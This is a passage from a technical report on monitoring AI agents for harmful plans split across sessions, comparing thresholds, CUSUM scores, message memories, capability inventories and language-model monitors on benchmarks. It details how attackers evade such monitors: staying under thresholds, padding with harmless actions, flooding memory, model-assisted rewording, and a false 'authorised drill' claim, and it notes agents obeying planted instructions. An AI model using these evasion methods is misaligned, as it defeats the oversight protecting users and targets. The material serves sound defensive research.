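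An AI provider could run the same test on its own monitor by checking whether unusually many users stop just short of the level that triggers an alert. Bunching there would be a useful warning, but its absence would be less reassuring than at a bank, because the test assumes that people have a reason to make each piece as large as possible. A launderer has one, since every extra deposit means more fees, more time and more risk from involving other people. An extra agent session takes very little money or effort, so an attacker can stay well below any plausible threshold.

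Lowering a reporting threshold changes the amount at which people have a reason to split transactions. Under FinCEN's *Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2026), money services businesses in parts of Texas and New Mexico must report cash transactions of $1,000 to $10,000 from September 3, 2026 to March 1, 2027. FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) explains that the order replaced one that also covered parts of Arizona and California. The first version, in 2025, had a $200 threshold, which officials raised to $1,000 partly to reduce the burden on legitimate businesses, according to *FinCEN Expands Southwest Border GTO, Raises Reporting Threshold*. FinCEN evidently expects customers to adapt to the new threshold too, since it encourages businesses to file voluntary SARs on people who evade it.

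A monitor of agents will need a threshold for alerts, but not for keeping records. Nershi found no bunching where exchanges screened everyone, which is a reason to start every user's total with the first action. If a monitor ignored users until they had made, for example, 50 requests in a day, an attacker could do useful work unrecorded by staying below that number. A monitor that blocks actions also has trouble keeping its alert threshold secret, because each block shows the user roughly where the threshold is.

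### Calendar periods and rolling periods

A calendar window resets at a fixed time, such as midnight. A rolling window covers a fixed length of time ending at each new action. The US daily total uses the business day, and Canada has tried both kinds of window.

Under the 2006 Canadian rule, FINTRAC told businesses to use a rolling 24-hour window, but it accepted a fixed window from those whose systems could not support a rolling one. Suppose a business's fixed window runs from 9 a.m. to 9 a.m., and a customer makes three $6,000 deposits, at 9:30 a.m. on Monday and at 8 a.m. and 10 a.m. on Tuesday. The fixed window combines the first two deposits and leaves the third as what FINTRAC called an "orphan", although it came only two hours after the second. A rolling window also combines the second and third, but the second deposit then appears in two reports.

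Canada later switched to the fixed window. Under FINTRAC's 2023 guidance, each business chooses when its 24-hour window begins and counts each transaction in only one window. A fixed window is simpler to run and audit, but it again leaves orphans. Businesses must therefore also look for suspicious patterns across all windows, much as US banks do.

If a monitor allows a user 10 sensitive actions per calendar day, the user can take 10 just before midnight and 10 just after, for 20 in a few minutes. A rolling 24-hour window prevents this because no 24-hour period can contain more than 10. Over a 30-day month, though, both versions allow 300 actions, so neither stops a patient attacker who stays under the limit every day. A rolling window takes little extra work in software, so there is little reason to use a calendar window for raising alerts.

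Real attacks run at very different speeds. The espionage campaign Anthropic uncovered made several requests per second at its peak, while the Hephaestus operators' campaigns lasted for months. A one-hour total of activity would suit the espionage campaign but be nearly useless for the Hephaestus ones. A monitor can keep several totals, such as over an hour, a day and three months, just as banks combine a daily sum with longer monitoring of the account.

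In 2000 FinCEN suggested that US banks file again at least every 90 days if suspicious activity continues after a first report. Many in the industry came to treat this as an obligation, but FinCEN made clear in 2025 that it is optional. A bank that follows the schedule detects the activity on day 0, files its first SAR by day 30, gathers another 90 days of activity up to day 120 and files again by day 150, which is far too slow for agents.

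### Whose activity to add up when an agent acts

Canadian banks keep up to three totals for cash deposits: by who makes the deposit, on whose behalf it is made, and who receives the money. FINTRAC gives the example of Ted, who deposits $8,000 into his own account and $6,000 into Sally's, while Sally deposits $5,000 into Ted's. Ted has deposited $14,000 and received $13,000. The bank must file a report for each total, because neither report contains all three deposits.

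The same division works for agents. The account that runs the session corresponds to the depositor. The person whose instructions the agent follows is usually the user, but may be an outsider who planted text in a web page. Whatever the action affects, such as a company under attack or a file the agent edits, corresponds to the recipient. One action can therefore count toward several totals.

Separate totals for each role can still miss a connection. In another of FINTRAC's examples, Martha deposits $9,000 into Mike's account, and Iris deposits $4,000 into Tom's account on Martha's behalf. Martha is involved in $13,000 of deposits, but no total includes both because she made one herself and Iris made the other for her. An agent monitor has no legal reason to copy this separation. It can check an account in every role at once, for example as both the author of a planted document and the user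 who later collects the result.

A monitor should also add up activity across tools. IRS examiners check whether a customer has wired part of a sum and bought money orders with the rest, because a business that totals each service separately would miss the split. Similarly, a monitor that totals web searches and emails separately would count the parts of the phishing kit described earlier in different totals.

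Adding up activity by session is easiest, because the monitor does not need to know who anyone is. But this cannot catch a plan spread over several sessions, which is how Isak and Dressman's attackers were most successful. Adding up activity by user account combines those sessions, but it fails when one person uses several accounts and hides the connection. Finding linked accounts requires the network methods used against smurfing.

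Adding up activity across an organisation can catch colleagues who divide a plan among themselves, but it also often groups unrelated actions that only look like a plan. In any ordinary week at a web design company of 500 people, somebody looks up an employee, somebody copies a login page and somebody drafts a password email, which together resemble preparation for phishing. A sensible default, based on FinCEN's approach to companies that share an owner, is to treat employees as separate until there is evidence that they are working together, such as one person's output turning up as another person's input. From then on, the monitor can add their activity together.

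Adding up activity by target is useful when the attackers have nothing visible in common except the victim. If one account collects staff names at a hospital, a second copies the hospital's login page and a third drafts an email to its staff, only a total for the hospital includes all three steps. But well-known organisations also attract a lot of harmless activity from customers, job applicants and journalists, and their own IT staff may generate the most.

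Sometimes the harm builds up in a shared file or codebase, an *artefact*, while every session that touches it looks routine. In *MOSAIC-Bench*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) gave nine coding agents 199 chains of three ordinary-looking engineering tickets. Each chain was safe until the third ticket, and the agents produced exploitable code in 53% to 86% of the chains. Language models that reviewed the combined changes as routine code approved about a quarter of the confirmed vulnerabilities. A small model told to review the changes from an attacker's perspective caught 88.4% of the vulnerabilities and flagged 4.6% of 608 real code changes. The tickets could come from different people and go to different sessions, so the codebase may be the only place where all the changes can be seen together. Adding up the changes to a codebase shows that it has become dangerous, but not which contributor, if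 any, intended that.

| Entity | What it catches | What it misses | Whom it wrongly joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session | A plan carried out in one run | A plan spread over fresh sessions | Few people, but unrelated jobs within a long session |
| User account | One person working over many sessions | Several accounts or several people | People who share a login |
| Payment card | Several accounts with one payer | Accounts with different payers | Families, and staff on a company card |
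| Organisation | Colleagues who divide a plan | Plans that involve outsiders | Employees doing unrelated work |
| Target | Unconnected accounts aimed at one victim | Early steps that name no target | Customers, journalists and the target's own staff |
| Shared artefact | Harm that builds up in one file or codebase | Parts that someone assembles elsewhere | Every contributor to a busy project |
| Document the agent read | Planted text that affects many users | Plans that come from the user | Innocent readers of the same page |
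| The agent itself | Misbehaviour spread over many users' tasks | Plans in which the agent only follows orders | Users who happen to have the same agent |

No single row covers every way a plan can arise, so a monitor needs several entities, and each one adds false alarms. If a monitor keeps five totals for every user, and each wrongly flags 1% of harmless users independently of the others, together they will flag 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%, of harmless users. In practice the totals overlap and the increase is smaller, but a defender should still measure what each additional entity contributes before keeping it.

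### How a long window makes harmless people look guilty

Window length matters even more when a monitor looks for a set of components rather than a sum. Suppose it raises an alert once a user has carried out all five steps of the phishing kit. In a made-up case, a harmless user who does varied office work has a 10% chance of carrying out each step in any given week, and the steps are independent. The chance of having done a particular step at least once in *n* weeks is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, and the chance of having done all five is that figure to the fifth power:

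| Window | Chance of having done a given step | Chance of having done all five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 10% | 0.001% |
| 4 weeks | 34% | 0.5% |
| 12 weeks | 72% | 19% |
| 52 weeks | 99.6% | 98% |

A monitor that kept every user's full history would flag nearly all such users within a year. With a one-week window, it would flag hardly any of them, but it would also miss an attacker who took one step a week. The figures will differ in practice because real users' steps are not independent. Someone who copies one login page probably builds websites and will copy more. A user's chance of being flagged still rises with the length of the window, because a longer window can only add steps to the user's record.

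Adding up activity for a narrower entity can keep false alarms rare even over a long window. Suppose the same user's work is spread evenly over 20 client organisations, and the monitor raises an alert only if all five steps concern the same client. The weekly chance of a given step for a given client is then 0.5%. Over 52 weeks, the chance of completing the set is about 0.06% for any one client and about 1.3% for at least one of the 20, compared with 98% if the monitor ignores which client each step concerns. A phishing attacker usually needs all the pieces to fit one organisation, so this condition reduces recall only slightly, as long as the monitor can tell which organisation each step concerns.

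It does not help with users such as a member of a company's own IT department, who does nearly all this work for a single organisation and whose false alarm rate over a year is still close to 98%. For such users, the monitor would have to use a shorter window or take into account that testing and maintaining that organisation's systems is their job, much as a bank considers a customer's occupation before deciding that regular cash deposits are suspicious.

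A provider also has to store the activity it wants to add up. US banks must keep copies of their CTRs for five years, according to the FFIEC. An AI provider that deletes its logs after 30 days cannot use a 90-day window unless it keeps a summary of each user's steps for longer. The summary takes less space and reveals less than the full conversations. However, the provider has to decide in advance which steps to record, and a reviewer who later checks an alert will no longer have the original text.

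## Accumulating evidence across steps and sessions

Agents' actions, unlike bank deposits, have no common unit, so the designer of an agent monitor has to choose what to accumulate. The monitor can add each action's level of suspicion to a running score. It can instead keep the most suspicious messages so that a language model can read them together. It can also keep a list of which components of known harms a user has obtained.

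### Adding up suspicion

A running score needs a number for each action. This can be the *likelihood ratio*, which is how often an observation occurs in attacks divided by how often it occurs in harmless use. If copying a login page makes up 3% of attackers' actions and 2% of harmless users' actions, its ratio is 1.5. A ratio above 1 is evidence of an attack, a ratio below 1 is evidence against one, and a ratio of 1 is not evidence either way.

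Each observation multiplies the odds that a user is an attacker by its likelihood ratio. If the odds start at 1 to 10,000 and the user's actions are independent, each with a ratio of 1.5, the odds reach even after 23 actions. If an attacker follows each of these actions with a harmless-looking one that has a ratio of 0.9, each pair multiplies the odds by only 1.35, and they reach even in the 31st pair. The odds fall over time if there are four harmless-looking actions for every suspicious one, and stay the same if every action has a ratio of 1.

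Weak evidence can take a long time to add up. The monitor in the earlier example sees only action types, which are almost equally common in attacks and in harmless use. An attacker would take about 4,200 actions on average before the evidence made an attack as likely as harmless use.

Assuming that actions are independent can also cause large errors. When a web developer copies 30 login pages for 30 clients, the copies are all part of one job and amount to one piece of evidence. A score that treats them as 30 independent actions, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would put the odds that the developer is an attacker at about 19 to 1.

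The *cumulative sum test*, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page devised in 1954 for industrial quality control, uses the logarithms of the ratios, so that the monitor can add instead of multiplying:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + log LR_t)

S_t is the score after action t, and LR_t is the likelihood ratio of that action. The score starts at 0 and cannot fall below it, and the monitor raises an alert when the score reaches a threshold. Each action adds the natural logarithm of its ratio to the score, so a ratio of 1.5 adds 0.41 and a ratio of 0.9 subtracts 0.11. Six actions with ratios of 0.9, 0.9, 1.5, 1.5, 0.9 and 1.5 produce scores of 0, 0, 0.41, 0.81, 0.71 and 1.11.

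The floor at zero prevents a harmless past from counting as credit. Without it, 1,000 actions with a ratio of 0.9 would bring the score to −105, and someone who then took over the account could carry out about 260 actions with a ratio of 1.5 before the score returned to zero. With the floor, the score equals the largest total over any run of actions that ends with the latest one, or zero if all those totals are negative. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which applies CUSUM to language models' reasoning, sets out this equivalence. The monitor therefore does not need an estimate of when an attack began.

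Because the score always reflects the most incriminating run of actions, it no longer gives the odds that a user is an attacker. A defender has to set the threshold by how often harmless users reach it. According to *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a review of such tests, a higher threshold means fewer false alarms but later detection, and CUSUM achieves the shortest possible worst-case delay for a given rate of false alarms. If the ratios are correct and the actions independent, a threshold of log 10,000, about 9.2, allows at most roughly one false alarm per 10,000 harmless actions. An attacker whose actions all have a ratio of 1.5 reaches it in 23 actions, but a harmless user who takes 100 actions a day could set off an alert every 100 days.

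Nobody knows the true ratios for agents' actions, so practical systems use a classifier's scores instead. *SafeDream* (2026), which detects attacks spread over a conversation, converts the risk score of each turn to log-odds and subtracts the average for harmless conversations. If that average corresponds to a risk of 10%, a turn with a risk of 15% adds 0.46 to the total. Few monitors would raise an alert over one such turn, but 20 in a row would add more than 9.

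Averaging the scores would lose this effect. *Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) points out that if every turn scores 0.5, any weighted average is also 0.5, however long the conversation, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.7 would never flag it. Corll's formula instead takes the highest score of any turn and adds 0.45 times the share of turns that contain a suspicious phrase. It adds further bonuses for signs such as several kinds of suspicious phrase. The formula caught 90.8% of 588 attacks and flagged 1.2% of 10,066 harmless conversations, almost all of them real.

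Decomposed plans would be much harder for this formula to detect. Corll assembled nearly all of the attacks from known attack phrases, and the formula caught none of the attacks in two other collections, which used innocuous language. Adding harmless turns also weakens the formula, because part of the score still depends on the share of turns that look suspicious. Four turns that score 0.5 are enough for an alert in a conversation of four turns, but not in one of 40, where the overall score is only 0.545.

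Corll's *Amplify, Don't Create* (2026) tested CUSUM on agent traces. Corll planted about four harmful instructions in each trace and kept each one's score below 0.50, the threshold for a single-event alert. Harmless events typically scored about 0.43, so an instruction could add to the total without raising an alert only if it scored between 0.43 and 0.50. In code-repository tasks, the planted instructions usually raised the total more than harmless insertions did, with an AUROC of 0.708. In a wider range of tasks, the classifier scored almost every action at about 0.42, harmful or not, and no setting of CUSUM could separate them.

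The second result is an example of the ratio of 1. The figures mean little, since they come from four attacks in the repository tasks and three in the others, but the arithmetic applies to any running score. Accumulation strengthens weak evidence only if the classifier responds differently to harmful and harmless actions.

### Keeping the most suspicious messages

A running score also discards the content of each message. If a copied login page adds little to the score when it appears, the monitor can't connect it with an email drafted a week later unless it has kept the text. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, all nine models that worked both ways were better at detecting decomposed plans when they read everything so far than when they read one message at a time. But rereading a user's whole history after every message takes a lot of compute, and the history may eventually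 be too long for the model. Keeping only a small selection of the history takes less compute.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested a memory of the prompts that a classifier rates as most harmful. To find questions for which an attacker would want a strong model, they started with several thousand multiple-choice biology questions and kept 50 that weak models usually got wrong, that a safety-trained model refused, and that several more compliant strong models answered the same way. A weak model then split each question into harmless-looking ones, put them to a strong model and combined the answers. GPT-5 answered only 1.3% of the questions correctly when asked directly, mostly because it refused, but the weak model answered 50.6% correctly with GPT-5's help.

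The monitor had to distinguish these split questions from split versions of milder questions that models normally answer. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, scored an AUROC of only 0.60 when it judged one prompt at a time. Training it on examples of the attack raised this to 0.76. Brown and colleagues also gave a classifier the user's most recent prompts. This worked well when half of an attacker's prompts were harmful, but the attacker could defeat it by sending enough harmless prompts to push the harmful ones out of that set.

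One method is to rank all of a user's prompts, up to 400, and keep the 30 that a trained classifier rates most harmful. With this selection as input, Llama 3 70B, a general-purpose language model, achieved an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.71 on single prompts. The trained Llama Guard improved only from 0.76 to 0.79. A defender who uses this method should therefore test a general-purpose model on the selected prompts before relying on a specialised classifier.

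Filler still caused many false alarms. When one prompt in 400 was harmful and the monitor had a recall of 90%, its precision was 18.4% with the memory and 0.4% without it. This comparison probably overstates the memory's benefit, because the 18.4% is a share of flagged users and the 0.4% is a share of flagged prompts, and harmful users were likely far more common in the test than harmful prompts. The paper also reports a "false positive rate" of 81.6% with the memory, but this is one minus precision, so it is the share of flagged users who were harmless rather than the share of harmless users who were flagged.

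The selection depends on a classifier that judges each prompt alone. Brown and colleagues assume that an attacker's harmful prompts will look at least somewhat worse than most harmless ones. If they don't, the memory fills with other prompts, and even an excellent reader never receives the harmful ones.

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compared using a memory with reading everything. Its test collection, CSTM-Bench, has 54 synthetic scenarios, each a series of sessions with an agent in a set role such as customer support. An attack appears in 26 scenarios, 14 contain ordinary work, and 14 contain harmless work that follows the pattern of an attack, such as a long run of routine approvals that ends with a request to approve something else too.

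Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the scenarios in three ways. It read each session alone, all the messages in one log, or a memory with room for 50 entries. A program filled the memory by measuring how far each message was from examples of what the agent's role permits and keeping the messages beyond a cutoff.

Azarafrooz then made the attacks harder to detect by having Claude Opus 4.7 reword the sessions that the single-session judge had flagged. The rewording had to preserve details that linked the sessions, such as web addresses and file names. With up to six attempts per session, Claude got 90 of the 113 sessions past the judge.

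| What the model read | Original attacks caught, of 26 | Reworded attacks caught, of 26 | Ordinary work flagged, of 14 | Attack-shaped work flagged, of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 26 | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| The full log | 23 | 13 | 0 | 7 |
| The memory | 25 | 19 | 0 | 3 |

Reading the full log did no better than reading single sessions on the reworded attacks, although every log fitted easily into the model's context. In five cases, the model detected the plan only when it read the full log. In six others, it objected to a session read alone but not to the same session within a long log of seemingly authorised work. Together, the two methods caught 19 of the reworded attacks, as many as the memory did, but with far more false alarms.

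The memory's advantage is uncertain. With only 26 attacks, the 95% confidence interval for its recall on the reworded attacks runs from about 54% to 86%, and the interval for the full log runs from 32% to 68%. Each attack scenario also had only 22 to 40 messages, so the memory, which had room for 50, never had to drop one for lack of space. If the advantage is real, it came from the cutoff, the order in which the model read the messages, or the different instructions it received with the memory. The test doesn't show how well the memory would work after thousands of messages, when a monitor would need it most. All the models that judged or reworded the attacks also came from one company, and Azarafrooz presents the results as a first indication.

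CSTM-Bench also includes attacks in which the attacker adds a final session, claiming that the earlier ones were part of an authorised drill and asking the monitor to withdraw its alert. The benchmark counts the attack as missed if the monitor complies. This is a sensible rule for any stored evidence, because the monitor cannot verify such a claim from the message alone.

### Keeping a list of components

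Isak and Dressman argue that a memory of suspicious messages has to discard things too early. A copied login page becomes incriminating only when the same user also has a password-reset email with a link to it, and that email may come weeks later. Their detector, Magnet, keeps a *capability inventory*, a running list of the components of known harms that a user has obtained. It works in four steps:

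1. Experts list the components that each known attack requires.
2. After each session, a language model reads what the agent produced and marks every component on the list with 1 if the session yielded it and 0 if it did not.
3. The monitor combines the user's sessions with the logical operation OR, so a component counts as 1 if any session yielded it.
4. The monitor raises an alert when the user has at least k of the n components of any attack.

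Suppose the list for phishing has four components, in this order: the target's email address, a copied login page, a password-reset email and a link from the email to the page. A user's first five sessions produce the records 1000, 0100, 0100, 0000 and 0010. The inventory is then 1110, or three components of four. A monitor with k set to 3 raises an alert after the fifth session, while one with k set to 4 raises no alert until a later session adds the link.

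The second login page adds nothing to the inventory, so the web developer with 30 clients still has only one component. The language model reads only the agent's output, not the user's requests, so a user cannot change the inventory by claiming to be a student or a security tester. Each alert lists the components found, which gives a reviewer something definite to check.

Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with the single-session detector mentioned earlier and with a memory of the 20 messages most similar to descriptions of attack components. All three used the same language model. The table includes *F1*, a combined measure of precision and recall that is high only when both are high (2 × precision × recall ÷ their sum). The counts are calculated from Isak and Dressman's percentages for the 336 scenarios, assuming that half of the scenarios were attacks.

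| Detector | Recall | F1 | Attacks caught, of 168 | Harmless scenarios flagged, of 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 44.6% | 61.0% | 75 | 3 |
| Compressed memory | 72.0% | 81.8% | 121 | 7 |
| Capability inventory | 75.0% | 84.0% | 126 | 6 |

Both ways of combining sessions caught many more attacks. The inventory caught only five more than the memory, too few to show that it is the better method. Both also flagged about 4% of the harmless scenarios, and at that rate false alarms would far outnumber real attacks in ordinary traffic.

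Isak and Dressman then tested whether an attacker could flood the record with repeated messages. In 100 attacks, they copied the messages of one session up to 25 times. The memory's recall fell from 59% without copies to 43% with 25, as copies took up its 20 places. The inventory's recall fell from 73% to 66%.

The results in between were erratic. The memory's recall rose to 70% with five copies, while the inventory's fell to 62% with 15. Repeating a session cannot remove a component from an inventory, so swings of about ten points probably come from inconsistent judgments by the language model. Only the memory's drop at 20 copies and above is clearly larger than that. This drop may not occur with every memory. The one Azarafrooz tested merges similar entries when it runs out of room, so identical messages would share one entry.

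The inventory can detect only attacks whose components somebody has listed, and Isak and Dressman studied only phishing and incendiary devices. The inventory also does not record whether components concern the same target, unless the monitor keeps a separate inventory for each target.

The tests also assumed an attacker who uses one user ID and does not adapt to the monitor. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) observes more generally that defences with a memory have succeeded in tests where the monitor could see the whole shared history. Even with a single account, an attacker could obtain one component from another company's model or write it by hand. Setting k below n allows for a missing component but also makes harmless users more likely to set off an alert.

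### Why components have to expire

Magnet keeps every component permanently, which amounts to a window that never closes. In a made-up example, an attack has four components, and each appears in 2% of a harmless user's sessions, independently of the others. The same calculation as for the five phishing steps earlier gives these chances:

| Sessions | Has a given component | Has all four | Has at least three |
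|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 0.1% | 2% |
| 50 | 64% | 16% | 54% |
| 200 | 98% | 93% | 99.8% |

A full inventory therefore becomes weaker evidence of an attack as a user's history grows. If every attacker eventually collects all four components, the likelihood ratio of a full inventory is about 890 after 10 sessions, 6 after 50 and 1.07 after 200, which is almost no evidence. The 336 scenarios did not test this problem well, because their harmless material came from public ChatGPT conversations and failed attacks.

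Removing components after a while solves much of the problem. If each component in the example expires after 10 sessions, the chance that a harmless user holds all four at once during 200 sessions is at most 7%, compared with 93% if nothing expires. But an attacker can easily evade a limit based on the number of sessions by running four harmless sessions between one component and the next. The attacker then obtains the fourth component 15 sessions after the first, when the first has already expired.

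A time limit is harder to evade because running extra sessions doesn't make components expire sooner. If components expire after 90 days, an attacker has to spread the plan over more than three months. Very active harmless users can still collect a full set of components within 90 days, so time limits reduce false alarms less for them than for occasional users. A defender could require more evidence before flagging users with many sessions, but an attacker could then run extra sessions to qualify for the more lenient standard.

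Components also differ in how long they remain informative. If a component appears in 0.01% of harmless sessions, only 2% of harmless users will have produced it after 200 sessions, so a monitor can reasonably keep a record of it for years. The record of a copied login page should expire much sooner, because many people need one for ordinary work. To set these limits, a provider has to measure how often each component appears in its own harmless traffic, especially among the professions that produce that component most.

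## Reading a whole session with a language-model monitor

A defender can give a general-purpose language model the whole trace and ask, in plain English, how suspicious it looks. This requires neither the list of components that a capability inventory needs nor the classifier for individual steps that a running score needs. The model has learned from its training data how fraud and phishing usually proceed, so it may recognise a plan that no expert described in advance.

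With the main prompts in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, the monitor writes two or three sentences of reasoning and then gives a score from 1 (harmless) to 10 (clearly malicious). A model can give the same text different scores, so the researchers averaged five answers for most models. The monitor raises an alert the first time the score reaches the defender's chosen threshold.

### What the monitor reads, when it scores and what it judges

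Monitors of this kind differ in which part of the trace they read, how often they score it, and whether they judge the conversation or the agent's action. The benchmark includes these four designs:

| Monitor | What it reads | When it scores | What it judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-message | The agent's latest message | After each agent message | The action in that message |
| Sequential | Everything so far | After every message | The overall intent of the tasks |
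| Action | Everything so far | After each agent message | The agent's latest action |
| Extract-and-evaluate | Quotes from everything so far | After each agent message | How suspicious the agent's behaviour is |

Extract-and-evaluate calls a language model twice. The first call copies at least five quotes from the trace that bear on whether the agent is doing something suspicious. The second call scores those quotes, given the user's first request but not the rest of the trace.

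Reading more of the trace does not always help a monitor. In Anthropic's coding agent, a language model can allow or block risky actions before they run, in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this monitor reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own messages or the tool results. This prevents the agent from persuading the monitor to approve an action, and keeps instructions planted in a web page from reaching the monitor. When Anthropic restored the omitted text, the monitor did worse on a test of actions that went beyond what the user wanted. A version that read only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

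The more often a monitor rereads the session to score it, the more text it has to process. Decomposed plans in the benchmark's main set average about 30 messages. If each message were 200 tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), reading the whole trace once would take 6,000 tokens, while rereading the trace so far after every message would take 93,000 in total.

Anthropic's monitor saves money by skipping low-risk actions, such as reading files or editing them inside the user's project. It checks the remaining actions in two stages. The first stage, a quick and deliberately cautious yes-or-no check, flagged 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic employees. The second stage reconsidered the flagged actions with written reasoning, which reduced the false positive rate to 0.4%. The full system missed 17% of 52 real actions that overstepped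 the user's wishes.

These figures are a poor guide to how well the monitor detects decomposed plans, because it compares each action with what the user has authorised, and in the phishing example the user asks for every step. Anthropic built the feature for agents that overstep, make mistakes, follow planted instructions or pursue their own aims, and does not list malicious users among the threats it covers.

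Agents can also divide a plan within a single session. A main agent often delegates parts of its work to helper agents, and each helper receives its instruction as though a user had written it. A monitor that reads only one helper's trace judges only a single innocuous task. Anthropic's monitor therefore checks each instruction when the main agent hands it over and reviews the helper's actions before the results go back. The main agent's trace is the natural place to look for a plan divided this way, since it contains every instruction the agent sent.

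### A sequential monitor for decomposed plans

Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues proposed a monitor of this kind in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2025). After each request, it reads all the requests so far, estimates the probability that they serve a harmful goal, and stops the agent if the estimate passes a threshold. To test it, they assembled DecomposedHarm, a collection of 4,634 tasks for agents, image generators and question-answering models, each with a version split into harmless-looking parts. The split versions succeeded against GPT-4o 87% of the time on average.

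A small language model with a carefully written prompt stopped 93% of the attacks. It outperformed Llama Guard 4 and o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, while cutting costs by 90% and delay by 50%. An attack counts as stopped if the monitor raises an alert no later than the request that makes the harmful goal achievable. Even an alert at the first request counts, however little evidence there is at that point, so a defender has to weigh the 93% against the share of harmless conversations the monitor flags.

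The benchmark's researchers reran these prompts with newer models on simulated agent traces and measured false alarms. With Gemma 4 as the monitor, the plainest prompt caught 94% of harmful traces while flagging no more than 10% of harmless ones. Prompts with worked examples led monitors to give 10% to 31% of harmless traces the highest possible score, so no threshold could bring the false positive rate below that. Chen and colleagues had found such examples effective, so a prompt that works well on one dataset may raise far too many alerts on another.

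An attacker can try to hide a plan by mixing in unrelated tasks. Chen and colleagues found that their monitor remained robust when they added many random tasks and used automated attempts to defeat it. *Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm*, a smaller study with 50 agent tasks, found the opposite. Its monitors judged intent correctly up to 86% of the time, but their accuracy dropped sharply when unrelated tasks were added. Neither basic changes to the prompt nor combining several monitors reliably helped.

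In the newer benchmark, the mixed traces typically contain about three harmless requests alongside seven harmful ones, and adding the harmless requests lowered recall by at most five percentage points. A little filler within one session therefore has a limited effect on these monitors. Given the conflicting results, a defender should also test mixtures with far more harmless requests, such as the ratio of one harmful prompt in 400 at which Brown and colleagues saw so many false alarms.

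### Measuring when the alert comes

The benchmark has about 6,200 traces. It includes 1,164 harmful decomposed plans, half of them with harmless requests mixed in, and 583 harmless traces for comparison. Another 2,828 traces contain planted instructions, and 1,644 are copies of harmful traces in which the agent refuses partway through. The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations, allowing each to flag at most 10% of harmless traces.

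The email-theft trace described earlier shows why timing should be measured separately. The agent drafts a deceptive email at message 14, but the harm window runs from message 25, when the agent commits to sending the email, to message 68. Within that window, it collects passwords from the replies, logs in to the company's portal, gathers financial information and, at message 67, commits to emailing its findings to an outsider.

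Suppose a monitor gives the draft at message 14 a score of 6, message 25 an 8 and message 67 a 9, with lower scores everywhere else. With a threshold of 9, the first alert comes at message 67, and with a threshold of 8, it comes at message 25. Both are inside the harm window. With a threshold of 6, the first alert comes at message 14, which is too early. All three alerts count as successes in recall. AUC (called AUROC in earlier sections) does not reflect timing either, because here it is calculated from only the highest score in each trace.

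The benchmark therefore also reports how often the first alert falls inside the window. These are the results with Gemma 4 as the monitor:

| Monitor | AUC, decomposed plans | Recall, decomposed plans | First alert in harm window, decomposed plans | AUC, planted instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-message | 0.904 | 78% | 33% | 0.921 |
| Sequential | 0.960 | 96% | 17% | 0.521 |
| Action | 0.952 | 94% | 43% | 0.985 |
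| Extract-and-evaluate | 0.953 | 93% | 50% | 0.990 |

Of the four monitors, the sequential monitor is the best at separating harmful decomposed plans from harmless work but the worst at timing its first alert. The timing figures are optimistic because each uses the threshold that gave the best timing within the 10% limit. When thresholds were fixed in advance on separate harmless traces, the share of first alerts inside the window fell to 4% for the sequential monitor, 21% for the action monitor and 38% for extract-and-evaluate.

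Using a single window for the whole trace also gives full credit to late alerts, such as one at message 67, when the agent has already stolen employees' passwords and used them. *MobileGrail* (2026), a paper on agents that operate phones, gives each harmful event its own window, which ends at the step where the harm occurs. By that standard, a monitor of the email trace would have to raise an alert before the deceptive emails went out, again before the login, and again before the final transfer.

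### Planted instructions and the agent's response

The traces with planted instructions come in three versions. In two, the agent obeys the planted text and either finishes or abandons the user's task. In the third, which counts as harmless, it ignores the planted text and finishes the user's task. Every trace therefore contains malicious text, and a monitor that judges the conversation finds a malicious goal whether or not the agent pursues it. The sequential monitor gave 63% of the harmless traces a score of 10, so no threshold could flag fewer than 63% of them. Its AUC was 0.521, close to chance.

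Judging the agent's action removes most of this problem. The action monitor receives the same history but rates only the agent's latest action, and its AUC is 0.985. It also placed 95% of its first alerts inside the harm window, which for planted instructions is usually just two messages long. Changing the plainest of the 2025 prompts to include the agent's messages and judge its latest action had a similar effect, raising the AUC from 0.511 to 0.852. On decomposed plans, the action monitor's AUC was only 0.008 below the sequential monitor's, so a defender who can run just one monitor loses little by judging actions.

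Specialised guard models also did worse on planted instructions than on decomposed plans. Llama Guard 4's AUC fell from 0.913 to 0.803, and Qwen3Guard's from 0.897 to 0.634. Their categories describe harmful content, and none covers an agent obeying an instruction that its user never gave. Model size also matters for detecting planted instructions. In the Qwen3.5 family, the action monitor's AUC on them was 0.98 with a 27-billion-parameter model and 0.81 with a 2-billion-parameter one, though the smaller model still reached 0.90 on decomposed plans.

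A deployer may want to know about planted text even when the agent ignores it. Anthropic uses a separate detector that scans tool results for such text and adds a warning to what the agent reads, so an innocent user can carry on working.

### Why first alerts come too early

When a monitor's first alert on a decomposed plan falls outside the harm window, it nearly always comes early. For every monitor, the first alert came late in at most 3% of harmful traces.

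Part of the sequential monitor's poor timing comes from scoring the user's messages. In the email trace, the user asks the agent to send the deceptive email at message 24, and the agent commits to doing so at message 25. A monitor that judges overall intent may well flag the request, one message before the window opens. Counting only the scores on agent messages raised the share of first alerts inside the window from 17% to 41%, close to the action monitor's 43%.

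Most of the other early alerts concern preparation. The researchers examined 21 of them, seven from each of three monitors. Eighteen were on steps such as drafting a phishing message or profiling a private person, which the benchmark does not count as harmful in themselves. Two were on steps that were already harmful, so the benchmark's window started too late in those cases. One had no apparent justification. Starting the window four messages earlier raised the share of first alerts inside it by 14 to 27 percentage points across the five monitors tested.

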